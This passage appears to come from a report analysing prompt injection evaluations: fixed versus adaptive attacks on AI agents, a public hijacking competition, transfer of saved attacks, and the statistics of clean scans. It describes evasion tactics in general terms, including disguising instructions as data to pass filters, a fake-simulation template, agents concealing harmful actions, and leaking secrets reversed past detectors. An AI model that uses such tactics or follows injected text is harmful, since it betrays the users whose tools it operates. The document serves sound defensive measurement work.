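A tester can also remove the effect of retrying by adapting the attack before the test starts. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes such a test on the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's own attacks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against this model using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace, then tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks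 succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. AgentDojo normally gives an attack one attempt per scenario, so the gap reflects a better attack rather than more tries.

The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, although nobody had adapted them to those environments. An attacker who has found such a text for a given model can store and reuse it, and a corpus that included it would have given a very different result from one without it.

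In a separate test of retrying, CAISI repeated the same attacks 25 times on five injection tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success on every task, 25 attempts would almost certainly have broken all five, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. Adaptation raised the success rate far more than repetition did in these tests, although the two tests used different tasks.

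Jain and colleagues tested how well successful attacks transfer to other models. They saved the attack texts from 62 contests that the attacker had won and replayed each sequence three times against each of the three defenders. The texts succeeded in 67% of replays against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. Texts that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while texts that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

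This helps explain why fixed corpora, whose prompts mostly worked on some earlier model, give such low attack success rates on new systems. Those rates do not show how well the team's assistant would resist an attacker who adapted prompts based on its responses.

### Smaller gaps and reversals

Most attackers have fewer resources than the group that broke the 12 defenses. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to test what an attacker with limited resources could do. An attacker model gets six rounds to write an injection and is told only how many times each version succeeded. The same injection has to work across several user requests, because someone who plants text in a document cannot know what the user will ask. Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on five models, using the same 389 AgentDojo cases for the fixed template and the adaptive attack. Each case pairs a user task with an injection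 task.

| Defense on GPT-4o-mini | Fixed | Adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The fixed attack template succeeded in none of 389 cases against either PIGuard or CaMeL. If the trials are independent, the 95% upper bound on each success rate is 0.77%. A scan with this template would have given the same result for both defenses, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 28% of cases against PIGuard and in none against CaMeL.

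The difference comes from how the two defenses work. PIGuard looks for text that reads like an instruction, so an attack can get past it by presenting the malicious request as ordinary data. CaMeL has one language model write a program from the user's request alone, before it sees any untrusted data, and then checks where the arguments of each tool call came from. Rewording an injection doesn't change its origin. With CaMeL, the agent completed only 26% of its ordinary tasks in this test, down from 67%. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that plan before they read untrusted data, because the attack would have been impossible in most of their scenarios. Their 12 results therefore provide little evidence about such designs.

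In several rows the adaptive rate is lower than the fixed one. It was also lower on undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 34.7% compared with 50.4%. This is partly because AutoDojo had to report a newly written text, even though it starts its search from known attacks, including the fixed template. Ma and colleagues set this rule to measure what the adaptation added. Where the blunt template already worked, the subtler new texts were often worse at getting the agent to obey. A real attacker could keep using the template, and so could succeed at least 50.4% of the time on undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash.

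More feedback did not always help the attacker. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacker model the reason for each failure and PIGuard's internal scores, its success rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model seems to have focused on getting past the filter and written texts that the agent then did not act on. Extra information did help in Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON. On Llama 3.3, their search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the defense and in 95% with a full description of it.

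He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller average gap in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They ran several fixed attacks and six adaptive ones against a range of defenses and recorded the highest success rate each type achieved. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

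The fixed-attack average comes from 420 cases and the adaptive-attack average from 40, because running all six adaptive attacks on the full set would have cost too much. He and colleagues chose those 40 from cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable. That is a sensible way to test a defense hard, but it probably makes the adaptive rate higher than it would have been on the full set.

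Taking the highest of several rates adds a further bias, which is larger in small samples. If all six adaptive attacks had a true rate of 40%, each rate measured on 40 cases would typically be off by about eight points, and the highest of six independent measurements would average about 50%. The bias is smaller here because the attacks share the same cases, but it barely affects the fixed attacks, which have 420 cases.

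He and colleagues also report averages over all the attacks of each type, which avoid this second problem. Across the seven existing defenses, the average success rate is 12.9% for fixed attacks and 23.9% for adaptive attacks, a gap of 11 points instead of 20.

| Defense on Qwen3-4B | Fixed, average of five attacks | Adaptive, average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
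| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The gap disappears for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, even though the choice of cases favoured the adaptive attacks. It is widest for defenses that fixed attacks rarely beat, except for RETA, the defense that He and colleagues propose. These averages understate the danger because an attacker would use the best attack available. But they do show that much of the 20-point gap depends on how the researchers summarised their results.

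RETA trains the agent to check, before each tool call, whether the call follows from the user's request. The most successful adaptive attack against it on Qwen3-4B succeeded in three of 40 cases (7.5%), which is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%. This is a good result, because the same attacks succeeded much more often against most other defenses, but RETA's developers ran the attacks themselves. Data Sentinel's developers also had encouraging adaptive results before another group attacked it more successfully.

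### What the gap measures

PIGuard appears in three of these studies, always on AgentDojo, so its results show how far the adaptive rate can vary for one defense.

| Study | Model | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| Nasr and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28.0% |
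| Ma and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 0% | 10.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 4.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0.8% |

Defenses with a fixed attack success rate of zero had adaptive rates from 0.8% to 71%. Multiplying the fixed rate by some factor can't predict the adaptive rate, since any multiple of zero is zero. Multiplying the upper bound on the fixed rate would not help either, because that bound mainly reflects how many cases the tester ran.

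Differences between the models account for some of the spread. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the same attack method with the same budget had success rates from 0.8% to 28.0%. Even without a defense, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a fixed rate of 0.3% and an adaptive rate of 1.8%, so its low rate with PIGuard is weak evidence that PIGuard works.

Attack success rates also depend on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues used up to 800 queries to tailor a text to each scenario, and they could see the filter's confidence score. Ma and colleagues' attacker had six rounds, saw only success counts and had to use the same text for many requests. Jain and colleagues organised a public competition in which everyone attacked and defended with the same model, gpt-oss-20b. The success rate still varied by 23 percentage points between the attackers' programs and by 27 between the defenders' programs.

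Attack success rates also depend on the tasks tested. Ma and colleagues sorted their cases by how much the user had left open. When PIGuard protected GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17% of cases where the user had specified the action and all its details. It succeeded in 54% of cases where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document asked, though this figure comes from only 24 cases. With the same model and filter, an assistant that works through to-do lists would have a larger gap between fixed and adaptive attack success rates than one that only answers precise requests.

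The gap between the fixed and adaptive rates measures how much one attacker, with a given budget and kind of feedback, gains over one set of stored texts on one system. The gap can be wide because the attacker is strong, or because the stored texts are old and developers have trained against them. It can be narrow because the defense is sound, as CaMeL's design suggests, or because the fixed attack already succeeds so often that an adaptive one can add little, as with undefended GPT-4o-mini.

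The studies do support caution about low fixed rates. Every defense that Nasr and colleagues tested looked much weaker under adaptive attack, and most of the defenses that did well against fixed attacks in the two 2026 AgentDojo studies did worse against adaptive ones. The team that saw no successful attacks in 520 prompts cannot calculate its own adaptive rate from these results, but it can measure one without a large budget. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, where the fixed template had never worked, AutoDojo reached a 26% success rate after two rounds.

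## Low average success rates in attacks on frontier models

Attackers who adapt their texts still fail on most attempts, so the average success rate can be low even when every model is vulnerable to some attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a result from a public competition to hijack AI agents through text they read, such as emails and code comments. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2% of attempts), at least once against each model.

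### How the competition worked

Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, ran the competition over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, took part in the work. Each scenario specified a user's request, a place where the attacker could insert text, and a harmful action that the attacker had to make the agent take. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker has to make the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

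Participants saw the conversation up to that point, knew which action they had to cause, and could read the agent's response before trying again. The website hid the models' names, so they could not choose a target by reputation.

In nearly every scenario, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid what it had done. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply. The concealment requirement lowers the reported rates considerably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action on about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those cases, for a success rate of 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 0.5%, but it concealed the harmful action in only 24% of the cases where it took it, so it must have taken that action on about 2% of attempts.

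### What enters the denominator

An attempt is one text sent to one model in one scenario. The researchers removed exact repeats of a text against the same model and scenario, but a text with one word changed counts as a new attempt. Dziemian and colleagues divide the 8,648 successes by all attempts, including drafts that participants dropped after seeing them fail, which gives a rate of 3.2%. The rate is 12.8% if the successes are divided by only the 67,634 attempts that participants chose to submit for judging. A working attack that nobody submitted counts as a failure.

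Counting scenarios instead of attempts gives much higher success rates. The table compares the models with the lowest and highest rates and leaves out four pilot scenarios.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 (35%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |

Both models count as broken, but nobody succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios, even though participants averaged more than 300 attempts per scenario. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they should have broken about 30 scenarios. They broke 13, so either some scenarios were much harder than others or participants concentrated their attempts on a few.

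Some participants also made far more attempts than others. The 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the attempts, and one person's attempts tend to resemble each other, like variants of a template. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the success rate in scenarios where the agent uses tools such as email. The interval is so narrow that they appear to have treated every attempt as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

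The average attack success rate also depends on the mix of scenarios. It was 4.8% for tool use, 3.1% for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, and 2.5% for coding. Three models could not process images, so their averages exclude the screenshot scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro had its worst result in those scenarios (16.2%). Without them, it would still rank last, but by a smaller margin.

### Attempts per success

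The average success rate per attempt is most useful as a measure of effort. Participants needed about 12 attempts per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Opus 4.5. That difference is substantial for an attacker who has to plant each text in a real inbox.

The average of 200 attempts per success does not show how long a particular goal would take, because it combines easy scenarios with ones that nobody broke, and people with very different skills. Nor is it a measure of whether a working attack exists, since one success in 12,000 attempts would show that as well as 60 would.

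Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) concludes from this that more effort always produced more successes. That description seems right, but part of the growth may come from reuse. The curves for several models steepen after a few thousand attempts, possibly because someone found an effective strategy and participants then applied it repeatedly.

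Dziemian also argues that a 0.5% success rate is too high for agents that may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But the rate applies only to attacks, and most inputs are not attacks. If an agent reads 5,000 inputs a day and one in a thousand is an attack as effective as the competition's average, the agent faces five attacks a day, and one succeeds about every 40 days. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

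Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely see the whole conversation. They also tested without the vendors' filters, which probably raised the rates further. But the rates are averages that include beginners' failed drafts, so a skilled attacker could exceed them even with less information.

### Reusing a successful attack

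After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each pair of model and scenario, against the original 13 models and two others. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had succeeded against a model did so again.

For Opus 4.5, an average attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, while a text that had already worked once had at least a 50% chance of working again, which is at least 100 times higher.

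Attacks also transferred to other models, mainly from robust models to weaker ones. The table shows how often attacks that succeeded against one model also succeeded against others.

| Attacks that had beaten | On Claude Opus 4.5 | On other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | at least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | more than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (276 attacks) | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

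A fixed corpus can thus give almost any result, depending on where its texts came from. If a tester had scanned Opus 4.5 with the 276 attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, almost none would have succeeded. If none had, the upper bound on the success rate would be 1.1%. At least half of the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 itself would have succeeded.

Gray Swan has published 95 of the attacks on Qwen, selected because they failed on every closed model in the retest. This avoids releasing attacks that work on those closed models, but it also makes the public set a poor test of them. Scanning one of them with this set will probably find few or no successful attacks.

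CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes that attacks that succeeded on robust models tended to work on weaker ones, but not vice versa. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit a more fundamental weakness in how language models follow instructions. Selection could produce the same pattern without a shared weakness, because only very strong attacks work on a robust model, while both strong and simple ones work on a weak model. The evidence for Opus 4.5 comes from only 44 attacks. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may inflate the transfer rates.

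Some attacks worked across scenarios with only small changes. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical successful texts that covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. A single participant wrote all 63, presenting the task as a simulation with a fake control panel.

The group contains only successes, so it doesn't show how often the template failed. The researchers also classified all attempts by strategy. Those that presented the task as a simulation, game or fiction succeeded 3.7% of the time, close to the overall average. The template was probably better than most in that category, but an attacker who borrows it should still expect to adjust it and try more than once.

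### Results by number of attempts

Some developers now report prompt injection results for different numbers of attempts in their system cards, which describe how they tested a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan saved from its competitions in early 2026. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios, was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were not written for Astra, so both figures measure repeated attempts with stored texts.

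OpenAI also tested the model against indirect injections from an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The attack success rate per query fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra, so the test is easier than one with an unfamiliar attacker would be. OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests from the card because recent models do too well on them for the results to distinguish between models.

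Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), shortens the comparison to "more resistant than Opus 5".

The figures for Opus 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* for that model (July 2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes its results on Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For older models, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, and VentureBeat reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical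 interface without extra safeguards. The last column of the table shows what the rate would be if each attempt succeeded independently with the one-attempt probability.

| Model | One attempt | More attempts | Prediction from one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
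| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The measured rate is below the prediction in every row, most clearly at 100 and 200 attempts. This is expected when some scenarios are much harder than others. Even so, allowing 15 attempts against Opus 5 multiplies the rate by ten.

In Gray Swan's tests, Opus 4.5 had one-attempt attack success rates of 0.5% for all attempts in the competition, 2.5% for the saved successes against all models, and 4.7% on the benchmark of very strong attacks. The model was nominally the same each time, though its settings may have differed. Much of the difference in rates probably comes from how many weak attacks each test included.

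Rates are even harder to compare across developers' cards. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's card gives 27.0%, apparently because the two developers used different selections of attacks. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% therefore don't show that Astra is four times as vulnerable.

Results also vary with the agent's task. The attack against Opus 4.6 succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts in the graphical interface but failed on all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In the graphical interface, safeguards lowered the 200-attempt success rate from 78.6% to 57.1%. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive automated attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards. Even the rate with safeguards is four times that model's one-attempt rate on the Gray Swan benchmark, although the benchmark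 also covers tasks other than coding.

Anthropic's best result is for browser agents. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios are a random sample of the ones that matter, such attacks could still succeed in as many as 2.3% of all relevant scenarios. That is a low rate for a browser agent, but 129 scenarios are too few to support the headline's suggestion that the problem may be solved.

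### How far low rates raise the cost of an attack

The falling rates are good evidence that successful attacks now take more effort. In Dziemian and colleagues' retest, the saved attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison somewhat favours Gemini 3 Pro, because 344 of the attacks were included because they had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack success rate on Opus 5 is less than half that on Opus 4.8 at both one and 15 attempts. An attacker who needs hundreds of tries spends more time and gives the defender more chances to notice. People who only reuse attacks that worked on weaker models may never succeed.

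Sharing a working attack can eliminate most of the attempts attackers would otherwise need. Suppose 50 attackers want the same result from a model, and each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. Working separately, they need about 200 attempts each. If the first to succeed shares an attack text that works half the time, the other 49 need about two attempts each, for a total of about 300, or six per attacker. Participants needed twice as many attempts per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the competition.

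This calculation assumes that all 50 face the same scenario and that the text keeps working. Real attackers face different users, tools and documents, so they would have to adapt the text, as participants did with the simulation template. Gray Swan also gives each laboratory the successful attacks on its own models to train against, and OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks found earlier. How much effort a shared attack saves therefore depends on how long it circulates before the developer learns of it, which none of these success rates measure.

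## How much a clean scan should change belief

The team whose 520 prompts produced no hits can calculate the odds that its assistant is weak by multiplying its odds from before the scan by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of a clean scan if the assistant is weak divided by the probability of a clean scan if it is sound. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence that the assistant is sound.

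### Updating even odds

Suppose a weak system has a 1% hit rate on prompts like these, a sound one has a 0.5% hit rate, and the trials are independent. A weak system then passes all 520 trials with probability 0.99⁵²⁰, or 0.54%, and a sound one with probability 0.995⁵²⁰, or 7.4%. A clean scan is therefore 0.073 times as likely for a weak system as for a sound one. If the team thought the two equally likely before the scan, the odds of weakness fall from 1 to 0.073, and the probability falls from 50% to 0.073 ÷ 1.073, or about 7%.

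If attacks succeed 0.1% of the time against a weak system and 0.05% of the time against a sound one, the weak system passes the scan 59% of the time and the sound one 77%. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.77, so a clean scan lowers the probability that a system is weak only from 50% to about 44%.

The starting odds matter too. A team that was 90% sure its assistant was weak would still put that probability at 40% after the clean scan in the first example. Undetected successes and shared templates also weaken the evidence. If the detector catches only 70% of successes, the 7% probability that the assistant is weak becomes 14%. If the prompts are 26 templates with 20 variants each, and the correlation between variants is 0.1, the 7% instead becomes 19% under the beta-binomial model.

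The ratio compares only the two rates the team chose. In the first example, even a sound system would produce at least one hit in 93% of scans, so a clean scan may well mean the true rate is below both rates.

### Common failures and rare ones

Kaur argues from this calculation that a clean scan is strong evidence about failures common enough that we would expect the scan to find several, but weak evidence about rare ones. The table starts from even odds and assumes the sound rate is half the weak rate, as Kaur does.

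| Weak and sound rates | Likelihood ratio of a clean scan | Probability of weakness after no hits | After one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 66% |

Kaur correctly emphasises that, for 520 prompts, a clean scan is stronger evidence than a single hit when the weak rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence below that. But in the top two rows, both results are evidence that the system is sound. A system with a 1% rate should produce about five hits, so even one hit is fewer than expected. A single hit counts against the system only if the weak rate is below about 0.27%.

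The figures in the last column are also right only if the hit is real. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test in which most of the reported jailbreaks were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that common string-matching detectors flag 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless responses. A flag therefore only triples the odds that a response is harmful, so if one response in 1,000 is harmful, about 0.3% of flags are correct.

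If the weak rate is 1%, it takes 138 clean prompts to halve the odds of weakness. At 0.1% it takes 1,386, and at 0.001% it takes 138,629. Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run, and concludes that developers should look for other kinds of evidence about the rarest failures instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

The ratio needs to be smaller when a mistake would be worse. If deploying a weak system is 100 times as bad as delaying a sound one, a team that starts from even odds needs a ratio of 0.01 or less before it deploys. Reaching 0.01 takes 915 clean prompts if the weak system's rate is 1% and 9,204 if it is 0.1%, so the team's 520 are too few in either case.

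### Limits of the argument

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. That matters little for the formula, which Kaur describes as elementary and anyone can check. The hit rates are less certain. Kaur assumed them based on sparse published estimates and calls them "defensible rather than authoritative". A team cannot tell from a clean scan which row of the table applies to its assistant, so the table is more useful for planning a scan than for interpreting one.

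Kaur also chose the factor of two between weak and sound, because safety reports often claim to have halved a failure rate. The most favourable alternative compares a weak system with one that never fails, so the ratio is just the probability that the weak system passes. The 7% in the top row then drops to 0.5%, but the 44% only drops to 37%, and the 49% hardly changes. Changing the factor therefore has little effect on the pessimistic half of Kaur's argument, but it can make the optimistic half much stronger or weaker than the table suggests.

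A clean scan is harder to interpret if the model recognises the test. If it refuses every prompt for that reason, all 520 refusals have the same cause, and further prompts add no evidence about robustness.

### Tests that separate weak systems from sound ones

The same reasoning applies to any attack procedure. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial produces a hit on a weak system and q₀ the chance that it does so on a sound one. After n independent trials without a hit,

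likelihood ratio = ((1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀))ⁿ

How much a clean scan should change belief depends on how far apart q₁ and q₀ are. Kaur invented the adaptive attack rates in the next table to illustrate this.

| Procedure, with no hits | q₁ | q₀ | Likelihood ratio | Probability of weakness, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 stored prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| One adaptive campaign | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% |
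| One adaptive campaign | 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 40% |
| One adaptive campaign | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |

If an attack succeeds 90% of the time on both weak and sound systems, its failure is no evidence of soundness. A trial here means a whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, revising each in light of the last reply, has run one trial. Counting it as 100 would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

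In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 16 AI agents write injections together, sharing notes and a ranking of the best attempts. Each of the 100 scenarios had a harmless goal unrelated to the assistant's task, such as getting an assistant that was booking a tutor to log someone's blood pressure. Using Gemini 3.6 Flash to write the attacks and at most 150 queries per scenario, the agents succeeded in 83 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash and in none against Gemini 4 Argon.

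If these two models represent weak and sound models, a single failed campaign on a randomly chosen scenario has a likelihood ratio of 0.17, weak to sound. The team would need about 3,500 stored prompts, all failing, to get a ratio that low if each prompt had a hit rate of 0.1% on the weak model and 0.05% on the sound one.

However, Argon counts as sound only against that attacker. When Argon itself wrote the attacks, the agents succeeded against it in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within 320. A failed adaptive campaign is therefore evidence of robustness to attackers of similar strength, and weaker evidence of robustness to stronger ones.

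### When "weak" means open to adaptive attack

The team may care less about its hit rate on stored prompts than about whether an adaptive attacker would usually succeed. If "weak" now means that an adaptive attacker would usually succeed, a sound system should nearly always pass the corpus, because such an attacker could also try the stored prompts. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to the share of weak systems that pass, and if nearly all of them pass, it is close to 1.

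The retested defenses give some idea of that share. In Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the adaptive search succeeded in at least 47% of scenarios for each of the 32 combinations of model and defense (counting "no defense" as one). In 12 of the 32, the fixed template never worked. If 12 in 32 were the general share, a clean result with that template would have a ratio of 0.38 and would lower the probability of weakness from 50% to 27%. But eight of those 12 combinations involve GPT-5 Mini, on which the template never worked, so for that model the ratio is 1 and a clean result should not change the probability.

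A corpus of 520 varied prompts would presumably expose more weak systems than one template does. But some recent models resist stored attacks about as well as GPT-5 Mini did. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, h4rm3l, a family of static templates that disguise a request, succeeded in 0.17% of roughly 50,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. If the trials were independent, a run of 520 of these attacks would produce no successes 41% of the time for Opus 4.8 and 81% of the time for Fable 5. An adaptive tree search succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts on the models in the study.

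Nasr and colleagues chose their 12 defenses to cover a range of techniques, not at random, and most had near-zero reported attack success rates when their developers published them. Using them to estimate how often weak systems pass is like estimating how often a medical test misses a disease by looking mainly at patients who tested negative. If the 12 had been a random sample of defenses with low attack success rates on fixed tests, and attacks had broken all of them, we could conclude with 95% confidence that attacks would break at least 78% of such defenses. The actual sample supports only the claim that many defenses of different kinds can pass a fixed test and still be weak.

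It also contains no defense that held, so it cannot show how robust defenses perform on the same test. The other AgentDojo studies include a few candidates for such a defense. Ma and colleagues' fixed template failed in every case against both PIGuard and CaMeL, but their adaptive attack succeeded only against PIGuard. In He and colleagues' tests, the fixed attacks succeeded about as rarely against PIGuard as against RETA, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than ten times as often against PIGuard. In both pairs, the fixed test barely distinguished the weaker defense from the stronger one. Two pairs are too few to estimate a ratio, but they agree with the GPT-5 Mini result.

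Adding more prompts of the same kind helps little once a corpus is large enough to expose almost every weak system that such prompts can expose. Suppose that four out of five weak systems never fail on these prompts, that the fifth fails on 1% of them, and that sound systems never fail. A clean scan of 52 prompts then lowers the probability that a system is weak from 50% to 48%. A clean scan of 520 lowers it to 44.5%, and one of 5,200 to 44.4%.

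He and colleagues' account of why defenses fail makes this scenario plausible. Many defenses, including PIGuard, judge whether a text resembles a known injection. An attacker could word a request to forward an earnings report as the conclusion of a morning meeting, and testing such a filter on thousands more commands would not show whether it catches that request.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a system the team already knows is vulnerable and scans the same way as its own. Scanning it helps the team estimate the chance that a weak system would pass, the numerator of the likelihood ratio.

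In medical testing, sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* gives the likelihood ratio of a negative result as (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity. For a scan, sensitivity is the share of weak systems that produce at least one hit.

Suppose the team scans ten assistants that attackers have already broken and gets a hit on nine, for an estimated sensitivity of 90%. If sound systems always pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and a clean scan lowers the probability of weakness from 50% to 9%. But with only ten controls, the scan's true miss rate could be as high as 39%, in which case the probability falls only to 28%.

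A single control provides very little evidence about a scan's sensitivity. It is still worth running, because a scan with a broken detector or a blocked connection also comes back clean.

The control must have the weakness the team is worried about. Garak's jailbreak probe got 161 hits on rnj-1-instruct, so it can find weaknesses in a model that fails on most of the prompts, but that is a low bar. For adaptive attacks, undefended GPT-5 Mini would have been a better control for the AgentDojo template. The template would have found nothing, and the tester would have learned that a clean result with it means little for similar models.

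According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models with a known dangerous capability but almost never publish how often their test procedure brings it out. Even a published figure may not apply to another system. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* notes that likelihood ratios vary with the setting, the patients and any earlier tests. For example, if developers have fixed everything that previous garak runs found, the remaining weaknesses are mostly ones that garak misses, so its sensitivity is lower than on systems nobody has scanned. The figure would also overstate the scan's sensitivity if the target detects that it is being tested and the control did not.

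Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, show how known failures can calibrate a test. The study comes from the University of Michigan and Swept AI, a company that sells tools for verifying defenses. An automated attacker used ten attacks per round to try to extract three secrets from a model's instructions. Five defenses that relied on the model broke after 39 to 277 rounds, with leaks that scored at least 0.9 on a severity scale from 0 to 1. In a 25-round trial, all five leaked something, but no leak scored above 0.7, so a tester who counted only leaks of 0.9 or more would have passed all five.

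A filter that blocks any response containing text from the instructions had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. By Kaur's method, those attacks count as six campaigns, three with the filter alone and three with other defenses added. More seriously, the detector also looked for the exact text of the instructions. If an attacker had got the model to write a secret backwards, the filter would have let it through and the detector would have recorded no leak. The clean result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that weakness, however many attacks were run. The researchers could have tested the detector on one planted response containing a reversed secret.

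### What garak's calibration adds

garak compares each result with those of a "bag" of other models. garak's *Calibration* describes how the developers choose them. They look for recent models of various sizes, take at most two from any provider, and prefer open-weight models because these are easier to test. For each combination of probe and detector, the scanner reports

Z = (pass rate of the target − average pass rate in the bag) ÷ standard deviation in the bag

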